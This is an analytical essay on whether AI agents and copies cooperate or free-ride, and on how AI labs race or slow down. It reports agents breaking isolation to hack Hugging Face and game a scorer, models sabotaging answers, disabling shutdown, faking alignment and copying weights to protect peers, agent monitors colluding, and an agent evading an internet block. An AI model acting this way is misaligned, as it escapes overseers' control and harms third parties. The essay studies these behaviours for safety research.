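Two copies with the same weights may have different instructions and memories. A copy that has learned its task is impossible has reasons to cheat that a copy close to success doesn't. The prediction argument works only to the extent that the copies face the same situation and know that they do.

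A copy that gets an invitation to conspire also can't easily tell whether it comes from an ally or from an overseer who is testing it. Suppose joining a genuine plot would be worth G to the copy, and falling for a trap would cost it L. Joining pays only if the share of invitations that are traps is less than

G/(G + L).

If being caught is nine times as bad for a copy as success is good, overseers can deter it by making one in ten invitations to collude a trap. These traps take little effort to send, and they also deter copies that never receive one, as long as those copies know about the practice.

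Deals between copies are also hard to enforce. No court would hold a copy to its promise, and many copies stop running when their task ends, so nobody can punish them afterwards. The last round of the Nottingham experiment posed the same problem. This matters for copies that each want something for themselves, since copies with an impersonal aim don't need enforcement.

Mohseni found free-riding among AIs that care about people. It could also arise among AIs that share a hostile aim, if each also wants to keep resources for itself.

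### Language models in public goods games

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether groups of seven agents running on the same model would free-ride. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Including a second allowance of 20 tokens for rewards and punishments, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if no one contributed anything.

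Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. An agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or fine it three. The agents saw what others had done in earlier rounds but couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free-rider when it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

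| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

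Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. Contributions among o1-mini agents fell towards zero over the rounds, whereas people in the 2006 experiment on which the design is based gave 18.3 tokens on average. The o1-mini agents often gave the textbook argument for free-riding in their written reasoning. They chose the group with sanctions, which might have kept contributions up, only 28% of the time.

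The o3-mini agents at medium effort never free-rode, so the results don't show that reasoning always produces free-riding, though these agents mostly gave about half their tokens whatever the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the o1-mini groups show that identical weights don't prevent free-riding when each copy has its own score. The same pattern held for o1-mini when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and reworded the prompt.

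Related work studies taking from a common resource instead of giving to one. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, smaller models kept using up the shared resource despite good intentions. This looks more like poor planning than free-riding, and a misaligned AI faction could suffer from either.

Telling a model that it is playing against itself has no consistent effect. In Long and Teplica's first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, but in some games the researchers told each model that its opponent was itself. In the first study, this tended to make the models other than Llama contribute less when they were instructed to put the group first, and more when they were instructed to be selfish. The difference was as much as 4 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasoning, the differences shrank, and GPT-4o and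 Sonnet 4 contributed less in most of the games where they were told they were playing themselves.

The third study used four real copies and 50 games for each combination of model and prompt. When told to favour the group, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing copies of itself. With selfish instructions, this knowledge made no significant difference to Sonnet 4, but Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 stopped contributing sooner. GPT-4o's differences weren't significant under any instructions. If the prediction argument described these models well, the selfish copies would have contributed everything once they knew who they were playing, but none of the four models reliably did.

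### Collusion and protection of peers

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests something closer to conspiracy. It studied pairs of agents that check each other's work under a rule that nobody can satisfy, so both have a reason to waive it. The researchers saved each pair's history once the pair had begun to collude, then restarted it under different conditions, such as with a new partner. The agent that stayed kept waiving the rule. As long as the reward continued, collusion formed again with the newcomer, even if the newcomer was a different model, and in two of the three models tested it formed faster than between two fresh agents. The collusion persisted through the agents' memory of earlier rounds, and part of that memory was often enough to sustain it.

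This weakens the idea that a faction would depend on shared weights to hold together. An agent that had learned to collude could recruit a stranger if both faced the same incentives. The study also suggests defending against collusion by erasing the agents' memories as well as replacing their partners.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model against their users' wishes. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned and copied out weights. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier working paper by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found the same in seven models, which had been given a simple task and not asked to protect anyone. Because the models protected peers that weren't copies of themselves, θ may be above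 zero even between different models. But staged tests can show that a model will protect a peer without showing how much it would give up to do so, and the size of θ depends on that.

*Colosseum* (2026) calls collusion unprompted when agents favour their own coalition even though their instructions give that no weight. It distinguishes this from collusion on paper, in which agents have instructions to collude but their actions barely change the outcome. A group of agents can therefore talk like a faction without being any more effective than separate agents.

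### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating without permission happened during a test. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments to measure its agents' hacking skills, running tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

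Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got out through weaknesses in shared software and broke into the company's servers.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not to gain power. They went to Hugging Face's data to look for clues. OpenAI said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", Fortune (2026) reported in July.

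A general method of fooling the scorer was a public good for the agents, because any of them could use it no matter which one found it. Theory would predict free-riding, but METR looked for it and didn't notice any. Agents usually shared what they found even when it did nothing for their own task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was running. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result.

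But these agents gave up little by cooperating. An agent with an impossible task had no better use for its remaining budget. Many of those that took the worst risks thought they had already disqualified themselves, and recruiters sought out agents whose budgets had almost run out. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, METR classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. In the model's terms, marginal cost was close to zero, so even a small θ produces a lot of effort.

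One case looks like free-riding, although METR doesn't call it that. An agent proposed a risky experiment to extract information from the scorer, and other agents tried it. When the proposer's turn came, it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and deleted its version minutes before submitting.

The agents also had trouble coordinating. They set up a system for claiming tasks and vetoing each other's plans, but some ignored it, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature can prove that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the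 sender is an ally, so the problem of traps remains.

OpenAI had set no such traps on the board, as far as METR reports, and no agent exposed the others. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it recognised the activity as malicious. The agents' silence is the most worrying evidence about cohesion, because a faction is much harder to discover if its reluctant members don't report it. But it is weak evidence about loyalty, since some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it.

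Cohesion also hurt the agents. They assumed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. OpenAI had no such check, and within hours the agents had answers that would have passed. Hundreds of them then spent days on a problem that didn't exist. They had read the same paper about the test and then reassured each other, so adding more agents didn't correct the error.

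It is unclear how far the incident shows that copies cooperate. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the agents may have understood each other's terse messages so quickly because they were instances of the same or similar models. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, and a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The cooperation may therefore be due as much to training as to shared weights.

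Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and that communication and concealment helped. If so, the agents cooperated because it suited each of them, and the cooperation might not survive a conflict of interest. They had no such conflict in July, since one agent's passing score did not reduce another's. Agents that seized servers or money would have to decide who got them, and the theory of how human allies quarrel over spoils would apply to these agents too.

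Only automated security checks defended against the agents while they organised, so the incident also wasn't a contest in the model's sense. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the experiment had ended their runs. Activity fell sharply afterwards. A faction that relies on a few coordinators gains some of the advantages of unity, but it may lose those advantages if the coordinators all stop at once.

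### Defenders who delegate to AI agents

Firms and governments already use AI agents to make decisions and monitor other agents, so the same experiments bear on the defending side. A government that let a model like o1-mini choose its contribution to a shared defence might contribute close to what theory predicts, without the generosity that people showed in the laboratory. A model like Llama-3.3-70B would contribute more readily, and could be exploited by allies whose agents don't.

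Several governments or labs might instead delegate to copies of the same model and hope that the copies cooperate across borders. Long and Teplica's results suggest that this would help with some models and instructions and hurt with others. It would also give every member of the coalition the same blind spots. If the copies were misaligned, the coalition's adversary would be making its decisions.

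Agents that monitor other agents pose the opposite problem, because a monitor that cooperates with the agent it is checking can't do its job. The agents in *Sticky Collusion* were supposed to verify each other's work but agreed to waive the rule. METR faced the same risk in its investigation. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but couldn't rule it out, and warned that their reports may have exaggerated how well the agents under review coordinated.

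## What AI labs, states and firms now do for shared defence

An AI company that skips a precaution may be free-riding, relying on others to provide the protection, or it may be racing, afraid that a rival will overtake it while it is being careful. Similarly, a village that sends nobody to the pass is free-riding if it expects its neighbours' men to hold it, and racing if it fears that a neighbour would seize its best field while its men were away.

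When the other villages send more men, the free-riding village sends fewer, but the racing village can send more because the neighbour it fears has also sent men away. A company may also do little because it doubts the danger or thinks it already does enough.

| Why an actor does little | When others do more, it | Its view of a rule that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | does less | In favour, if its own share is small enough |
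| Racing | does more | In favour |
| Doubts the danger | does the same | Against |
| Thinks it does enough | does the same | Indifferent, or against |

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

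Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it now wins less safely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

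s = μ/(e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 50% safety and five teams choose 20%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team's recklessness costs it something only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. An eleventh village left the valley's odds unchanged, but an extra team in this race makes disaster more likely.

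If the teams have no enmity toward each other, they all choose full safety, whereas the villages free-ride even though they wish each other well. The teams also respond to each other in the opposite way from the villages. If one of the two teams raised its safety from 50% to 60%, the other's best reply would be to raise its own to about 56%.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is one half, calculated from the paper's formulas. If μ is 1, a team that abandons safety entirely gains an advantage equal to the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 6, the advantage is one sixth of that gap.

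| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams to the race never makes it safer when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

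When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Openness about capabilities can therefore make a close race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this, because rivals who compare capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less.

Armstrong and his colleagues leave out any defence that teams could provide for each other, so their model can't be used to compare the effects of racing and free-riding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from the hazard that all labs share. If the contest is removed first, most of the gap between racing and coordinating labs closes, whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. In this model, racing does more harm than labs' neglect of harm to others.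 But the inputs, including a safety share of 5%, are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which players' unsafe choices depended on whether they had fallen behind, what their opponent did and how the first round had gone. The risk was private, so the players had no shared protection to free-ride on. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and the race was short.

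### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Earlier versions committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in Version 3.4, in force from 8 July.

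GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two reasons for the policy change. If Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

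The first reason Anthropic gives is racing. It doesn't claim, as a free-rider would, that other people's safety work makes its own unnecessary. Its new rule also resembles the model's equilibrium, in which a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The rule therefore offers the least protection in a close race, when danger is highest in the model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that the company had let people believe it was binding itself.

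A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses numbers to argue against stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would then fall by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every lab can make it. If three labs each believe they are 20 points safer than the other two, none of them will stop alone, and at least two of them are wrong.

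### After the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. The victim therefore did the initial work of detecting the attack.

OpenAI then slowed some of its own training to take precautions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run ten days later. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the pause covered only some frontier training, and that Anthropic saw no need for one. By 31 August, however, Anthropic had said in its own post that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments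 for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got past a block on internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the rules that followed. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. Each model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

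None of this looks like free-riding, because a company can't rely on others to contain its agents. Containment also protects OpenAI from lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment, and the joint-product model predicts that firms will provide this kind of defence, though not necessarily in time.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He says that AI labs work with far less redundancy than nuclear engineers, although losing control of AI could do more harm than a meltdown. He cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

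### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories, who see the companies' decisions up close, describe a race in which each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on 6 September (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The same day, the company announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. Doing both is hypocritical if OpenAI could safely slow down alone, but it makes sense for a company that would slow down if its competitors did.

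Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

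Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match Anthropic on evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Huamani and Chan (2026) listed several obstacles to an actual slowdown in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. They also reported that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public this year while it worked on safety.

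Companies can now be judged on the one step they promised to take alone. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors will get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

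The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered what was promised. He attributes this partly to intellectual property. An evaluator with full access would see the information competitors most want, so the shortfall looks more like a result of racing than of free-riding.

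### The delay at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and said that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models.

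Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A company that cared only about the race would not accept such a delay without getting something in return.

The delay may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the same computers for the next stage of work on those models.

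METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if Anthropic had lost six weeks of progress completely, the other 46 weeks of a year at that speed would produce as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

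Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had little to do with safety, because Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day.

Both companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. Each may have felt safer slowing down because the other had, but both were also reacting to the same incident, so the timing doesn't distinguish between these causes, just as Poland's and Germany's military budgets don't.

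Anthropic is testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged this safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every frontier company wait about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability and let a regulator extend the period.

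Anthropic would wait two weeks on its own and wants everyone to wait four to six times as long. Olson and Zeckhauser's allies showed the same gap between the defence each would buy for itself and what they would all buy together. Anthropic's gap comes from racing, since it would lose ground by waiting alone and much less if its rivals waited too. The gap is only a rough measure of the shortfall, because Amodei describes the 14 days as a first step and a trial, and 60 to 90 days is one chief executive's proposal.

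### Fixing your own software or everybody's

According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. The company is also replacing software from outside suppliers with versions it writes itself.

Writing private replacements for shared software comes closest to the free-riding that the theory predicts, because each replacement protects only the company that writes it. Anthropic is protecting itself while leaving others to fix the weaknesses that July's agents exploited. The decision also makes sense for security, since a company can check its own code more easily than a supplier's. Anthropic could still report the flaws it finds to suppliers, which would preserve much of the public benefit.

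### Those who think a slowdown unnecessary

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training frontier models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. He said the labs should be shut down if the experiments had become unsafe, and added that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

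A free-rider would be glad to see other companies slow down, and a racer would be glad to see everyone slow down. Huang and Zuckerberg objected to a general slowdown, so disagreement about the risk explains their position better than either motive. But they also have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to all the racers, and Meta is trying to catch up with companies that would like the race to go slower. In the race experiment, falling behind drove unsafe choices. An outsider can't tell how much of a sceptic's doubt comes from the evidence and how much from self-interest.

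Zuckerberg's argument also has some merit. If each company delays its own models whenever they seem dangerous, nobody needs a common pace. This works for dangers that a company can see and will suffer from itself, but less well for dangers that fall mostly on others.

### What governments have added

The government measures of 2026 differ widely in whether they create selective incentives.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, promising to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. The promise is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. Nvidia and Meta signed although Huang and Zuckerberg thought a slowdown unnecessary, which suggests that signing committed them to little. The accord may still help companies expect the same minimum from each other.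 OpenAI presented its agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord, though it had promised more in September.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Only companies that fail to comply are fined, so the fines are a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

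The largest fine, 3% of one year's turnover, may be too small to make a company in a race accept a delay. If a company's revenue doubles every year and a six-week delay sets its growth back by six weeks, its revenue at every later date will be about 8% lower than it would have been. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would cost far more than the fine. These duties concern a company's own models, however, and don't oblige anyone to help defend other companies or the public against someone else's AI.

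Illinois has an audit law. An audit can show how much a company really does, but it becomes a selective incentive only if a bad result hurts the company, for example through a penalty, a lawsuit or lost customers. Its value also depends on what the auditor gets to see. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its own policy alongside it. He fears that a company could submit one document for the law and follow another.

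The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote. It could speed up warnings, but it does not penalize a government that stays silent. Each government still treats the other's progress as a threat, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping American controls on chip exports. In the racing model, this corresponds to enmity close to 1, the hardest case.

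Amodei's proposed legislation would go further than any of these measures. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit frontier models, and regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. This would hurt a racing company more than a fine, because the company would lose the lead it gained by cutting corners. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the rules. Varian recommended this kind of negligence rule for defences that depend on the weakest link.

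Companies can also create selective incentives without a government. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". A company that adopts safer practices benefits by attracting recruits and sometimes customers. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws the others into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

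### What anyone has measured

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing used by OpenAI's new safety monitoring | about 20% | OpenAI |
| Technical staff that Anthropic has moved to safety and security work | dozens, with more than 100 others to follow | Anthropic |
| Security issues that Anthropic has fixed in its own systems | more than 18,000 | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | six people for four months | Apollo Research |
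| Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | about twice that of a year earlier | METR |

The companies reported the larger contributions themselves, and METR's independent estimate covers the speed of progress rather than the effort on defence. Apollo's team amounts to two years of one person's work. None of the figures is a share of a total budget. Moving a hundred people is a minor step for a company that has just raised $81 billion, though it would be a large one for a small department. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague to compare with a rival's share.

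AI has no equivalent of NATO's spending tables that covers labs, public safety institutes and joint bodies under a common definition, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* had to assume a value for its safety share.

It is just as unclear how much harm the Hugging Face breach did to each company. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders that it had done nothing to create, while OpenAI had to delay training and use extra computing. Amodei called the economic damage "minimal" but gave no figure. The division of harm matters because it indicates how much of the harm from careless testing falls on the careless company.

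### Do those with the most to lose already pay?

Arguably, the shortfall is small. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose from a disaster caused by their own models, and they have paused training, held back products and moved staff. Smaller companies can use what the leaders publish. On this view, the leaders are like a dominant ally that pays for nearly all of a coalition's defence and leaves it almost as safe as if it were united.

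However, a leading company would still bear only part of the total loss. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the damage were $300 billion and the company whose agents caused it bore $30 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth $300 million to the company and $3 billion to everyone combined. The company would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that achieved this, although the total benefit would be three times the cost. Making the company liable for all the damage would close the gap, but only up to what the company is worth.

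Others reply that nobody knows the right level, so nobody can call the present one too low. OpenAI's 20% could be far too little, or it could be wasted on monitors that catch nothing important. The right level depends on how likely a disaster is and how much each precaution reduces the risk, and Huang and Robinson would give very different answers.

Not knowing the right level of shared defence is no reason to assume the present level is right. Some of the companies that contribute most are asking for laws that would make them do more, which they would have little reason to do if they thought they were already doing enough. Companies sometimes want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. But his proposed waiting period would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would be among the first it slowed down.
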